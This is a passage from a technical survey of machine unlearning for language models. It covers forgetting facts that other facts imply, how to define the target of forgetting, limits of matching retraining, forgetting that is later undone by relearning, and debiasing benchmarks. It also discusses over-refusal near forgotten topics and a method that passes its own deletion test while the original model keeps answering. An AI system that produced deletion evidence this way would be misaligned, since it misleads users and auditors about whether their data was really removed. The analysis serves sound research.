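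Wang's team tested DUMIC on 100 facts about Harry Potter, such as Ron and Ginny Weasley being siblings, which follows from their having the same father. In each cell below, the first number measures how far unlearning weakened the paths, where 1 means it broke all of them. The second is the share of questions about nearby facts that the model answers as it did before.

| Model | Algorithm | Target facts only | Targets and all supporting facts | Targets and minimum cut |
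|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.963 / 0.707 | 0.926 / 0.745 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | NPO with a retain loss | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.947 / 0.613 | 0.883 / 0.891 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gradient ascent | 0.552 / 0.888 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.690 / 0.905 |
| Gemma 4 31B | NPO with a retain loss | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.999 / 0.196 | 0.583 / 0.844 |

The minimum cut is clearly better than removing every supporting fact, which ruined the Gemma models. On Qwen it also weakens the paths almost as much as full removal does. On Gemma it leaves many paths usable, perhaps because the search missed them. The search found 1,376 valid paths on Gemma, against 2,794 in the reference graph that the team built from the novels.

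The two measures also make the results look better than they are. The path score is an average, but one surviving path is enough to recover a fact. The measure of nearby facts excludes all the supporting facts, so a model isn't penalised for forgetting who Ron's father is.

When gradient ascent on Qwen targeted only the 100 facts, the path score was already 0.799, so forgetting had spread to unlisted supporting facts. This spread is a success in a test of deep unlearning but would be damage in a test of over-forgetting.

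Larger requests were also harder. The average path score on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, look for supporting training examples instead of supporting facts. Suppose a company must make its model forget that Acme plans to buy BetaAI for $850 million. Another document may say that Acme's largest investment this year is worth about $850 million. Ideally, the forget set would include every training example *j* for which

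$$\Delta_j=M(f)-M\big(f^{(-j)}\big)$$

is large enough. Here *M* measures how easily someone can recover the target from a model, *f* is the original model, and *f*^(−*j*) is a model trained without example *j*.

This ideal can miss documents that reveal the fact, because the comparison removes one example at a time and leaves the original statement of the fact in the training data. If two other documents also reveal it, removing either one may change almost nothing, so neither would qualify. The team's practical method, GraphSU, avoids this problem because it doesn't compute Δ. It links examples that share names, relations, values, meaning or gradient direction, then applies weaker forgetting to examples with weaker links to the request.

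On GPT-2 Medium, a small, older model, forgetting only the listed TOFU examples left the target recoverable in about 93% of attempts. GraphSU reduced this substantially, but 46.83% of attempts still succeeded.

Developers also can't safely unlearn every fact that might be relevant. In *Confess What You Know*, updates on facts the model had never learned disrupted retained knowledge far more than updates on facts it had memorised. DUMIC's check that the model knows each supporting fact is therefore a sensible precaution.

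### The boundary under each target

If the target is a text, the remaining training data determine where forgetting should stop, because the standard is a model retrained without that text, as in *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026). If pages outside the forget set mention the 73 seconds, the model should still know the fact. It may also deduce it from the two clock times if those remain in the data. The developer doesn't have to list neighbouring facts to protect. But if the requester wanted the model to forget the disaster itself, removing the text may change very little.

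If the target is a concept, the boundary separates facts to remove from facts to keep. Unlearning should remove all 25 Challenger facts, in every wording and language, and keep the shuttle's first flight. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, treat texts as equivalent if they express the same knowledge for the purposes of the task, and would remove the whole group. This definition handles translation well. In one of their examples, a model unlearned with NPO no longer answered a biology question in English but still answered it in Spanish. The definition is less suited to deduction, because the two clock times imply the number 73 but not the reverse.

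Deep unlearning removes a concept along with whatever implies it, so the removal extends into other subjects. For example, Christa McAuliffe, a teacher, was a member of Challenger's crew and died on 28 January 1986. Together these facts come close to revealing the Challenger disaster, but both belong in any account of her life. A developer who wants a model to forget the disaster has to either damage that account or leave in facts that nearly reveal it.

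If the target is a behaviour, the boundary lies between prompts. *LACUNA*'s format, for example, has two lists of prompts, one with unwanted outputs and one with harmless ones. A boundary between prompts allows distinctions that a boundary between facts can't express. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), for instance, includes a setting where a model should forget a topic in one language but keep it in all the others.

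The corresponding risk is over-refusal, where the model rejects valid questions near the forgotten subject. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (2026) describes this problem as underexplored. Deduction also makes it hard to decide where forgetting should stop. A user could deduce a forgotten fact by asking for the liftoff time in one conversation and the break-up time in another. Each answer is harmless on its own, so a test that checks one prompt at a time would miss the problem.

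Retraining could show whether the text view puts the boundary in a useful place. Researchers could add accounts of an invented shuttle accident to a training corpus, along with the shuttle's history and its crew's biographies, then retrain without the texts that describe the accident. If the new model failed every kind of question about the accident but still answered questions about the shuttle's history correctly, deleting text would be enough, and nobody would need to list neighbours. If it could still infer the facts about the accident from the biographies, a developer who wanted those facts gone would have to decide which biographical facts to cut.

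The results for JensUn++ give modest support to the concept view. The model never trained on indirect questions, yet none of them revealed a Challenger fact, so unlearning affected more than the kinds of prompt used in training. A stronger test would teach the unlearned model five of the 25 facts again and ask for the other 20. If it began giving those correctly much faster than a model that had never known them, unlearning would have changed how the model answers without removing the knowledge.

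These experiments would show which boundaries developers can achieve. To learn which one people want, researchers could show people who request unlearning some borderline cases, such as a correct answer in Spanish, McAuliffe's date of death or the two clock times. People who would accept any answer a retrained model might give are asking for a text to be removed. Those who object to every route to the fact want the concept removed, and those who object only in some settings are complaining about a behaviour.

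## What makes an unlearning intervention principled?

Researchers use "principled" for quite different virtues. Gandikota and colleagues call ELM principled because it matches a distribution derived from the model's own classifications. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the word for an analysis of the geometry of a model's internal representations. Neither use tells the person who made a request whether the developer has fulfilled it. Four other properties would help with that:

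- The developer states the target before running the test.
- There is a reference that defines success.
- There is evidence that the edited parts of the model carry the target.
- The effects on everything else have a known limit.

A method can have any one of these without the others.

### Stating the target in advance

A list of passages is the easiest target to fix in advance, since nobody can reinterpret it after seeing the results. A concept is harder to fix. Yamashita and colleagues give an exact condition for success, but what ELM removes depends on a strength setting that a developer could raise until the scores look right. Behaviour targets are easier to fix in advance because the tests are the target, so someone has to write them first. For example, the WMDP questions were public before most of the methods now tested on them existed.

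Even a careful benchmark can let early results influence what it asks models to forget and retain. *LACUNA*, which tests whether models forget personal details of invented people, tunes each method on people outside the final test. But its forget and retain sets always contain different kinds of detail, such as email addresses and phone numbers, because some methods did badly in preliminary experiments when both sets contained the same kind. Someone who wants a model to forget their phone number presumably wants it to remember other people's, so the design leaves out the most realistic case.

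### Can a developer match retraining?

Retraining is the firmest reference for a text target, but a developer can't always reproduce its result by updating the finished model. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) study algorithms that, like plain gradient ascent, receive only the model and the forget set, without retained data or training records.

They write 𝒜 for the training procedure and 𝒜̄ for the unlearning algorithm. Unlearning succeeds if, for every dataset *D* and every forget set *D_f* up to an agreed size,

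$$d_\alpha\Big(\bar{\mathcal{A}}\big(\mathcal{A}(D),\,D_f\big),\;\bar{\mathcal{A}}\big(\mathcal{A}(D\setminus D_f),\,\varnothing\big)\Big)\le\varepsilon$$

The first argument is the unlearned model. The second is the retrained model after the same algorithm has processed an empty request. That step looks odd, but some unlearning algorithms add random noise, and the retrained model needs the same noise for a fair comparison. The distance *d_α* is the Rényi divergence, which for a finite set of possible models *w* is

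$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_{w}P(w)^{\alpha}\,Q(w)^{1-\alpha},\qquad \alpha>1$$

taken in whichever direction is larger. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. An algorithm that ignored its inputs and always returned the same model would pass this test, so Radić and colleagues also require that an empty request leave a model close to how it was.

A forget-only algorithm, which receives only the trained model and the examples to remove, can't always match retraining. Suppose a classifier learns to label numbers as positive or negative and stores only the smallest positive example. One training set has positive examples at 3, 4 and 90, and another has them at 3, 80 and 90, so both produce the model "3". Retraining without the example at 3 gives "4" in the first case and "80" in the second. A forget-only algorithm receives the same model and the same request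 in both cases, so its output must follow the same distribution, which can't be close to both answers.

The theorem generalises this to *N* datasets that produce the same model but very different retrained ones. Suppose each retrained model stays within its own region, after an empty request, with probability at least 1 − *u*. The unlearning algorithm has a total probability of 1 to divide among the *N* regions, yet it has to be close to *N* distributions that each lie almost entirely in one of them. It follows that

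$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\max\left\{\log N+\frac{1}{\gamma}\log(1-u),\;\;\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{N-1}{N}-\log u\right\},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}$$

With *N* = 2, α = 2 and *u* = 0.001, ε must be at least 5.5. At that value, an outcome that is 99.9% likely after retraining may be only 50% likely after unlearning. For one standard kind of support vector machine, no fixed ε works for every dataset.

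A learner can avoid the problem by storing more. If the model contained its whole training set, the algorithm could recover the retained data and retrain. Radić and colleagues therefore calculate how much a model must memorise. For each possible request in turn, they count the information that the retrained model adds to the earlier ones, then sum these amounts. A threshold classifier like the one above might have 1,000 examples spread over about a million positions. For some distributions of data, the ordinary model holds 10 bits of information about its examples, but exact deletion of up to 100 of them requires at least 1,000 bits.

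All this depends on a demanding standard. If the requester wants only that the classifier never answer "3", any other number will do, and the algorithm doesn't need information about whether the next example was at 4 or 80. Radić and colleagues note that most forget-only methods for language models, including gradient ascent and NPO, have weaker aims like this. The researchers leave open whether such task-level forgetting needs much less memorisation. They also haven't calculated the bounds for current language models, which already memorise a lot, and their theorem doesn't cover algorithms that receive retained data. The theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt that forget-only methods can match retraining in general, but it doesn't show that we can't reliably stop a model from reciting a song.

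The order of training causes a related problem. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on four datasets in sequence, varying only the position of a safety dataset that taught the models to refuse. They then made each model unlearn that dataset. Retraining without it would give every version the same reference model. But when they applied gradient ascent to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the log-probability of the refusals fell by 14.9 if the safety data had come first and by only 2.9 if it had come last. The versions also diverged on mathematics problems. An algorithm that doesn't take the order into account can't bring them all to the same reference model. Yu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression, where the predictions of two models trained in opposite orders diverge exponentially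 during gradient ascent. Here too, the results don't cover methods that use retained data.

### Predicting what should remain

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* keeps retraining as the goal but works out what it implies for each answer. Other methods usually use a hand-picked replacement, such as a refusal, an even spread of probability over the possible answers, or just a low probability for the original one. A retrained model might do none of these. If other pages mention that Challenger broke apart after 73 seconds, it might still give that answer 30% of the time. A method that lowers the figure to 1% is at least 29 percentage points from the retrained model. Suppressing only one wording avoids this error but leaves the paraphrases.

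Let *p_D*(*y*|*q*) be the original model's probability of answering *y* to question *q*, and *p_R*(*y*|*q*) the retrained model's. The correction the researchers want is

$$\Delta(y,q)=\log p_D(y\mid q)-\log p_R(y\mid q)$$

Subtracting it from log *p_D* gives the retrained model's predictions exactly, but nobody knows *p_R* without retraining. Their method, EASE, estimates the correction with two small assistant models. The deletion assistant learns the forget set along with the retained examples closest to it in meaning. The compensation assistant learns only those close retained examples. For each next token, EASE combines their logits with the original model's:

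$$\ell_{\mathrm{EASE}}=\ell_D-\beta^{-}\ell^{-}+\beta^{+}\ell^{+}$$

Here ℓ⁻ comes from the deletion assistant, ℓ⁺ from the compensation assistant, and β⁻ and β⁺ are positive weights. The last term restores knowledge that the subtraction damages.

On TOFU's 5% task, the researchers compared the distribution of a score for forgotten examples in each unlearned model with its distribution in the retrained model. The divergence was 0.016 for EASE, 0.050 for ULD (an earlier method that also subtracts an assistant's logits) and 0.268 for SimNPO. The uncertainty ranges for EASE and ULD overlap, but comparison with a retrained model is the right kind of test for the stated goal.

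Elsewhere they depart from their own standard by treating it as better for a model to reproduce less of the forgotten content. They wrote 232 questions that each asked about one forgotten author and one retained author, and measured the overlap between the model's reply and the forgotten answer. The overlap was 0.245 for EASE and 0.315 for ULD, which they report as 22% less leakage. The retrained model, which is the reference, scored 0.282, so EASE was about as far below it as ULD was above it. Similarly, EASE's recitation score on MUSE's news articles was 13.08, below the retrained model's 20.16.

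The method's guarantee also requires the estimated correction to be accurate to within ε for every answer, apart from a constant that cancels out. Each probability is then within a factor of *e*^{2ε} of the retrained model's, but checking that accuracy requires the retrained model. EASE also depends heavily on which retained examples it uses. When they were chosen at random, its overall score on the 5% task fell from 0.59 to 0.34. This fits the forget-only theorem, since information missing from both the model and the forget set has to come from other data. Because EASE leaves the original weights unchanged, it can approximate a retrained model's predictions without removing anything from the original model.

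For a concept or behaviour, *p_R* still depends on which texts someone decides to leave out. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an unlearning request does not have to identify any part of the training data.

Developers of image classifiers can build a firm reference for removing a concept, because the training images are labelled. They can remove every image labelled "truck" and retrain. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) found that existing methods still did not match this reference, because they lowered the probability of the forgotten class without checking how the rest was distributed. A classifier that has never seen a truck would probably call one a car much more often than a frog. If an unlearned classifier spreads its guesses differently, an observer can tell that someone has altered it. Language-model benchmarks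 that check only whether the right answer is gone would miss the same kind of difference.

### Do the edited parts carry the target?

Several methods first locate the knowledge in the model and then edit only that part. The first step is hard to test because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Checking one location method against another shows only whether the two agree.

*LACUNA* solves this by choosing in advance which weights will store the information. It continued training two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and material about 1,200 invented people. It divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. Three groups contained the people to forget, and the other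 three contained the people to retain.

To score a method, the team took a random weight assigned to the forget groups and a random weight from elsewhere, and calculated the probability that the method's changes point more strongly to the first. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tested SimNPO and two methods designed to locate knowledge, AlphaEdit and MemFlex. For comparison, OracleGrad applies gradient ascent with a retain loss, but the team told it which weights to edit. These are the results for email addresses in the larger model:

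| Method | Forgotten tokens still predicted (%) | Average probability of retained answers (%) | Change in MMLU score | Location score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 1.5 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 1.6 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 99.9 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

None of the three ordinary methods located the knowledge much better than chance, and each did badly on at least one other measure. OracleGrad, which was given the location, did well on every measure with a very simple algorithm. Its location score is therefore uninformative, but its other scores suggest that knowing the location helps a great deal.

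The result may not carry over to ordinary dense models, which the team warn may not store memories in any small set of weights. Even in their own setup, the models failed to memorise enough when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data could confine it to particular weights from the start. That would suit the removal of specific texts, since developers can label each document before training, but it would suit the removal of a concept only if they could label every document about it.

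Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, look for the parts of a model that support a behaviour. They start from circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that approximately reproduces its outputs on a given dataset. They extract one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set, then convert both into logical formulas. They want an assignment of "keep" or "forget" to each component that switches the forget circuit off and leaves the retain circuit on:

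$$\Phi=\Phi_f\wedge\Phi_r\wedge\neg\,\mathrm{output}_f\wedge\mathrm{output}_r$$

Here Φ_f and Φ_r describe how the components in each circuit combine to produce its output.

Suppose the forget circuit needs both components A and B, while the retain circuit needs only B. Switching off A and keeping B satisfies the formula. If either A or B alone is enough for the forget circuit, the developer has to switch off both, but the retain circuit still needs B. Chen and colleagues call components like B in the second case "conflict neurons". They train the forget neurons with the forget loss alone, then the conflict neurons with both the forget and retain losses.

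In one experiment, the forget set was WMDP's cybersecurity questions and the retain set was a test of whether a text's sentiment is positive or negative. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 55.5% to 26.7%, close to guessing. Accuracy on sentiment rose from 72.7% to 91.0%, presumably because the model had trained on that task. WAGLE, the best earlier location method on this test, reached 29.2% on the hazardous questions and 77.1% on sentiment.

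It is less clear that CLUE found hazardous knowledge. Before unlearning, 3.7% of the neurons were forget neurons and 44.2% were conflict neurons, so most of the neurons involved in answering cybersecurity questions also helped to classify sentiment. When the team replaced cybersecurity with biosecurity, the figures were 3.9% and 44.1%, and the two topics' figures were even closer with the other three retain sets. The circuits may consist largely of the machinery for answering multiple-choice questions, although similar percentages don't prove that the neurons were the same. LOCUS controls for this better because it matches each hazardous question with a benign one in the same format. CLUE also edited 58% of the parameters, which is a lot for a method meant to be precise.

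### Limiting the effects elsewhere

A guarantee of closeness to a retrained model would limit the effects on every question, including those nobody thought to test, which is an important advantage of the text view in principle. But *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) reports that no existing method provides such guarantees for language models with billions of parameters. Developers therefore have to measure damage on a sample of questions for all three kinds of target, and the results are often poor. In the CLUE experiment on cybersecurity and sentiment, average accuracy on seven unrelated tests fell from 62.4% to 38.8%.

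Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, compared eleven methods on TOFU's 10% task. They tested forgetting, retained knowledge, whether an outsider could detect what the model had unlearned, and whether the developer could offer evidence of deletion. No method passed all four tests, and only direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a substitute answer, passed the test of retained knowledge. Yet in the EASE experiments, DPO reduced a Llama 2 model's usefulness on the same task to zero, so its success with one model and one group of settings is weak evidence that it limits damage in general.

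A more basic problem is that Tiwary and colleagues train models directly to pass their test for deletion. The test measures how far the log-probability of each answer has fallen from its value under the original model, and they treat a clear separation between forgotten and retained examples as evidence of deletion. In their full method, the original model drafts each reply, and the system rejects drafts to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. A company could therefore offer a user evidence of deletion while still answering questions with the model that contains the user's data.

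### Whether forgetting lasts

A model can pass every test at release and still recover the forgotten content during later training. Earlier experiments found this for ELM and LOCUS, and it now looks like a general weakness. Recovery can happen even when the later training data doesn't include the forgotten content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that similar sentence form matters more for recovery than a shared topic, whereas an earlier benchmark had identified topic as the main factor. Developers therefore can't rely on keeping a subject out of future training data to prevent recovery.

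*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers a partial explanation. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant components of a model's representations, which further training easily restores. Changes to minor components last longer. In *LACUNA*'s experiments, OracleGrad's models leaked the fewest email addresses after further training, so editing the right weights probably helps. But SimNPO was as resistant to relearning as OracleGrad for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, even though its location score was near chance.

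Whether recovery depends on the type of target is uncertain, because these experiments don't compare the same content as a text, a concept and a behaviour. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) comes closest to such a comparison. It describes small networks that learned an artificial grammar with rules at several levels, then trained on data without some of the rules. For a while, the networks could relearn the higher-level rules much faster than an untrained network learns them, but the lowest-level rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch. After enough training on the reduced data, a slower internal change also removed the advantage for the higher-level rules. If this pattern holds for language models, suppressed abstractions may persist longer than suppressed details, but a toy grammar is weak evidence for that.

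### Could a concept or behaviour have a firm reference?

Researchers could test this by measuring agreement. They would give several teams the same corpus and the same written definition of a concept, such as the Challenger disaster, and ask each team to mark every text that belongs to it. They would then train one model per team, excluding the texts that team marked, and several more models that all exclude the same team's texts but use different random seeds.

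If the models based on different teams' selections differed no more than models trained with different seeds, the definition would give a reference about as well defined as retraining without a listed text. If they differed more, the reference would depend partly on who marked the texts. The comparison would need to include borderline questions, such as when Christa McAuliffe died, because the choice of texts is most likely to affect the results there.

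A behaviour sometimes has a clear source, as when a student model acquires a preference from a biased teacher. Records of which data the teacher produced are then enough to define the reference model, which is retrained without that data. For a capability such as working out the formulas of toxic molecules, researchers could remove more and more of the relevant texts and retrain each time. If the capability fell to a minimum while other abilities remained intact, the model retrained at that point would be a natural reference. If it declined only as the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry declined, no particular retrained model would be the right reference. In that case, a developer could still promise that the model will refuse certain questions, but could not claim that it behaves as if it had never learned the answers.

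## What can be claimed about fairness?

A developer might claim that a model has unlearned a bias, such as the expectation that nurses are women, or that unlearning treats people from all groups equally. Each claim needs its own evidence. A model could stop expecting nurses to be women and still leak more personal data about people from small towns than about people from big cities. It could also forget everyone's data equally well and keep all its stereotypes.

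### Why bias fits none of the targets well

A model can learn bias from sentences that are harmless on their own. "The nurse said she was tired" is harmless, and a training corpus may contain thousands of sentences like it. The bias comes from such sentences using "she" more often than "he", so there is no single passage to delete. A developer can rebalance the corpus by adding copies with the pronouns swapped, a technique called counterfactual data augmentation, but this adds text instead of removing it.

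Removing a concept doesn't work well either, because many links between gender and other words are correct. *Towards Transfer Unlearning* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2024) points out that some debiasing methods can damage sentences such as "She gave birth to me", where gender matters.

A model also needs information about stereotypes to recognise them. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) describes a method that finds the neurons involved in recognising bias by prompting the model with questions, such as whether it is racial bias to believe that one race is better than another at solving problems. The method then strengthens those neurons while the model writes. It had the best average rank among the debiasing methods compared on five benchmarks. If recognising stereotypes helps a model avoid them, erasing all its information about stereotypes could make it more biased.

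Bias fits the behaviour view best, since people notice it in what a model writes. But a tester has to compare many outputs to detect it. One story about a female nurse doesn't show that a model is biased, whereas one recited page is enough to show that it recites. The right frequency of female nurses also isn't zero, because a model that never described a nurse as a woman would be biased too.

### Equalising instead of deleting

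Most of this research measures bias with pairs of sentences. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, give an example from StereoSet, a widely used benchmark. After the context "My neighbor is Hispanic", the stereotyped continuation is "He doesn't speak English" and the anti-stereotyped one is "He went to college and is a teacher". A third continuation, "Dogs have funny tails", is unrelated. The stereotype score is the percentage of the *N* examples in which the model gives the stereotyped version the higher probability:

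$$SS=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[P(\text{stereotype}_i)>P(\text{anti-stereotype}_i)\big]$$

StereoSet's stereotype score is the percentage of examples in which a model prefers a stereotypical continuation to an anti-stereotypical one, and its ideal is 50. A separate language score measures how often the model prefers a meaningful continuation to an unrelated one, and its ideal is 100. CrowS-Pairs, another common benchmark, has 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences covering nine kinds of bias.

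Some early work tried to reduce bias by subtracting it from a model's weights. In *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning*, Dige, Singh and colleagues (2024) used a method called task arithmetic. They trained LLaMA-2 7B on stereotyped sentences and hostile online comments, then subtracted 60% of the resulting weight change from the original model. Its score on CrowS-Pairs fell from 66.7 to 58.8, with almost no loss in its ability to predict ordinary text. Another method, which edited only the weights that seemed most involved in bias, reached 61.3 but harmed text prediction more. Neither method has a mechanism to make the score settle at 50, which would indicate no overall preference for stereotyped sentences.

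BiasUnlearn makes equality the explicit goal. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, require that for every neutral word *w*,

$$p(w\mid x_i,G_i;\hat\Theta)=p(w\mid x_j,G_j;\hat\Theta)$$

Here *x_i* and *x_j* are contexts that differ only in the group they mention, *G_i* or *G_j*, and Θ̂ stands for the model's parameters after debiasing. If the model gives "nurse" a probability of 4% after "The woman works as a", it should give "nurse" the same probability after "The man works as a". The model can still describe a woman as a nurse, so this isn't deletion in the sense that removing an address or a song is.

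The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{2\alpha_1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_s}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big]-\alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}_{D_a}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\alpha_3\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first part is the NPO loss, which makes the stereotyped sentences in *D_s* less likely. Here *r* is a sentence's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original one. The second part is ordinary training on the anti-stereotyped sentences in *D_a*. The third penalises the model for departing from its original predictions on unrelated sentences. The constants α₁, α₂ and α₃ weight the three parts.

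The first two parts push in the same direction, so training for too long can reverse the bias, and the model may come to associate nurses with men. To prevent this, BiasUnlearn mixes a few anti-stereotyped sentences into the forget set, so that the forget loss partly works against itself. It also checks the stereotype score on a development set during training. When the score for one type of bias drops below 50, the algorithm swaps that type's forget and retain sets, and from then on it makes the stereotyped sentences more likely. This is a sensible way to reach a balance, but it doesn't delete the stereotypes, since the algorithm sometimes trains the model towards them.

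The safeguards seem to matter. After 1,000 steps on a GPT-2 model, the full method scored 53.73, compared with 44.72 without the mixed-in sentences.

BiasEdit also aims for equality. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasEdit*, train small "editor" networks that generate changes to a few of the model's weights. Their debiasing loss is symmetric:

$$\mathcal{L}_d=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x_{\text{stereo}})\,\|\,P(x_{\text{anti}})\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x_{\text{anti}})\,\|\,P(x_{\text{stereo}})\big)$$

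It penalises a preference for either sentence in a pair, so it should penalise a reversed bias as much as the original one. A second loss discourages changes to the model's predictions for meaningless sentences.

The team behind BiasUnlearn tested both methods on StereoSet. All columns except the last are stereotype scores.

| Model | Overall | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion | Change in language score |
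|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 65.19 | 69.83 | 63.09 | 66.31 | 57.24 | |
| Mistral-7B, BiasUnlearn | 49.92 | 51.40 | 48.36 | 50.67 | 51.49 | −1.42 |
| Mistral-7B, BiasEdit | 45.93 | 46.66 | 45.21 | 46.06 | 51.14 | −13.56 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 67.69 | 75.29 | 68.40 | 65.24 | 64.69 | |
| Llama-3-8B, BiasUnlearn | 51.71 | 54.69 | 49.99 | 52.47 | 49.98 | −0.40 |
| Llama-3-8B, BiasEdit | 45.20 | 44.73 | 40.32 | 50.49 | 52.01 | −26.07 |

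BiasEdit overshot to 45.2 on Llama-3-8B, mostly because of the profession and gender categories. The language score fell from about 94 to 68, so the edited model rated the unrelated option more likely in nearly a third of cases.

BiasEdit's own paper reports milder damage. Llama-3-8B scored 49.18 for gender, 53.51 for race and 51.13 for religion, but its language score still fell by 10 to 13 points, a considerable loss of language ability. Xu and colleagues did not test profession, which may partly explain the milder damage.

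BiasUnlearn's scores are close to 50 partly by design, since the algorithm monitors the stereotype score and changes direction when it gets too low. CrowS-Pairs is a better test because the method didn't train on it. On Llama-3-8B, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 60.31 to 49.62 for gender and from 74.29 to 52.38 for religion. This is good evidence that the effect extends beyond one set of sentences, though only to another test of the same kind.

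### What a score of 50 can hide

The stereotype score records which sentence in each pair a model gives the higher probability, but not how much higher, so strong biases in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a test has four sentences of the form "The nurse said that ___ was tired", each with a different occupation. The table shows the probability that each of three invented models gives to the stereotyped pronoun when "he" and "she" are the only options.

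| Occupation | Stereotyped pronoun | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | she | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Secretary | she | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Surgeon | he | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Pilot | he | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| **Stereotype score** | | **50** | **50** | **100** |
| **Average distance from 0.5** | | **0.01** | **0.45** | **0.01** |

Model B gives "she" a probability of 95% whatever the occupation. This is a very strong gender bias, but the model gets a perfect score of 50 because half of the stereotypes are about women. Model C has almost no bias but gets the worst possible score. Separate scores for gender, race and religion don't solve the problem, because the cancelling happens within each type. The average distance of the probabilities from 0.5 distinguishes the models correctly and needs no extra data.

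The score also doesn't measure whether a model meets BiasUnlearn's own condition. One of BiasEdit's examples is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with "soft" as the stereotyped word and "determined" as the other. Suppose a model gives "soft" a probability of 2% and "determined" 1%, and gives the same figures when "girls" and "boys" are swapped. Each word is then equally likely for both groups, so the condition holds for them. But the test still counts this as a preference for the stereotype, because 2% is more than 1%. A model that ignored gender could therefore score well above or below 50, depending on which words are more common in general.

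Equal probability isn't an obvious ideal for some StereoSet entries. One entry pairs a sentence about a Hispanic neighbour who doesn't speak English with one about a Hispanic neighbour who is a teacher with a college education. These descriptions aren't opposites, and an unprejudiced speaker has no reason to find the two sentences equally likely.

### From sentences to decisions

A biased model harms people mostly when it makes or influences a judgement about someone. BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions, comes closer to testing such judgements. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) gives an example in which parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher. The question asks who is a good preschool teacher, and the correct answer is "Not answerable". Another version adds that the man has more experience and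 the woman has many bad reviews, which makes "The male teacher" correct. A fair model should therefore choose "Not answerable" when there is too little evidence and follow the evidence when there is enough, and a model that always chose "Not answerable" would get only half the questions right.

Selective Disentanglement Unlearning (SDU) uses BBQ for both training and testing. Liu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning*, want to remove biased answers without harming the model's reasoning. Their method works in three stages:

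1. Train a separate "shadow" copy of the model on biased answers and mark the weights with unusually large gradients. Then flip a small share of the marks at random, so the method doesn't depend too heavily on particular examples.
2. Train the original model on fair answers, measure how its activations differ between fair and biased examples, and calculate a correction from the difference.
3. Apply the correction to the marked weights only.

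These are the results for Mistral-7B, with accuracy in percent. Reasoning is the average over six general tests.

| Version | BBQ, no evidence | BBQ, with evidence | BBQ, overall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.97 | 42.69 | 44.33 | 52.61 |
| Ordinary training on fair answers | 82.90 | 83.71 | 83.35 | 50.53 |
| Gradient ascent on biased answers | 89.59 | 88.78 | 89.18 | 35.06 |
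| SDU | 89.51 | 92.37 | 90.94 | 50.93 |

SDU gives the best combination of results, but ordinary training on fair answers achieves most of the gain. Much of the gain may also come from the model learning to do this kind of question rather than becoming less biased. The original model answered only 42.69% of questions correctly when the text contained the evidence, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The test questions came from the same benchmark as the training questions, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested nothing else.

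A separate bias score looks at the direction of the answers. For questions with evidence it is

$$s=2\cdot\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{named}}}-1$$

where *n*_named is the number of answers that pick a person and *n*_biased is the number of those that match the stereotype. Questions without evidence use the same quantity multiplied by the error rate. The overall score went from 5.60% to −3.86%, so there was little overall bias to begin with, and afterwards a slight bias in the opposite direction. Like the stereotype score, this measure lets opposite biases cancel out.

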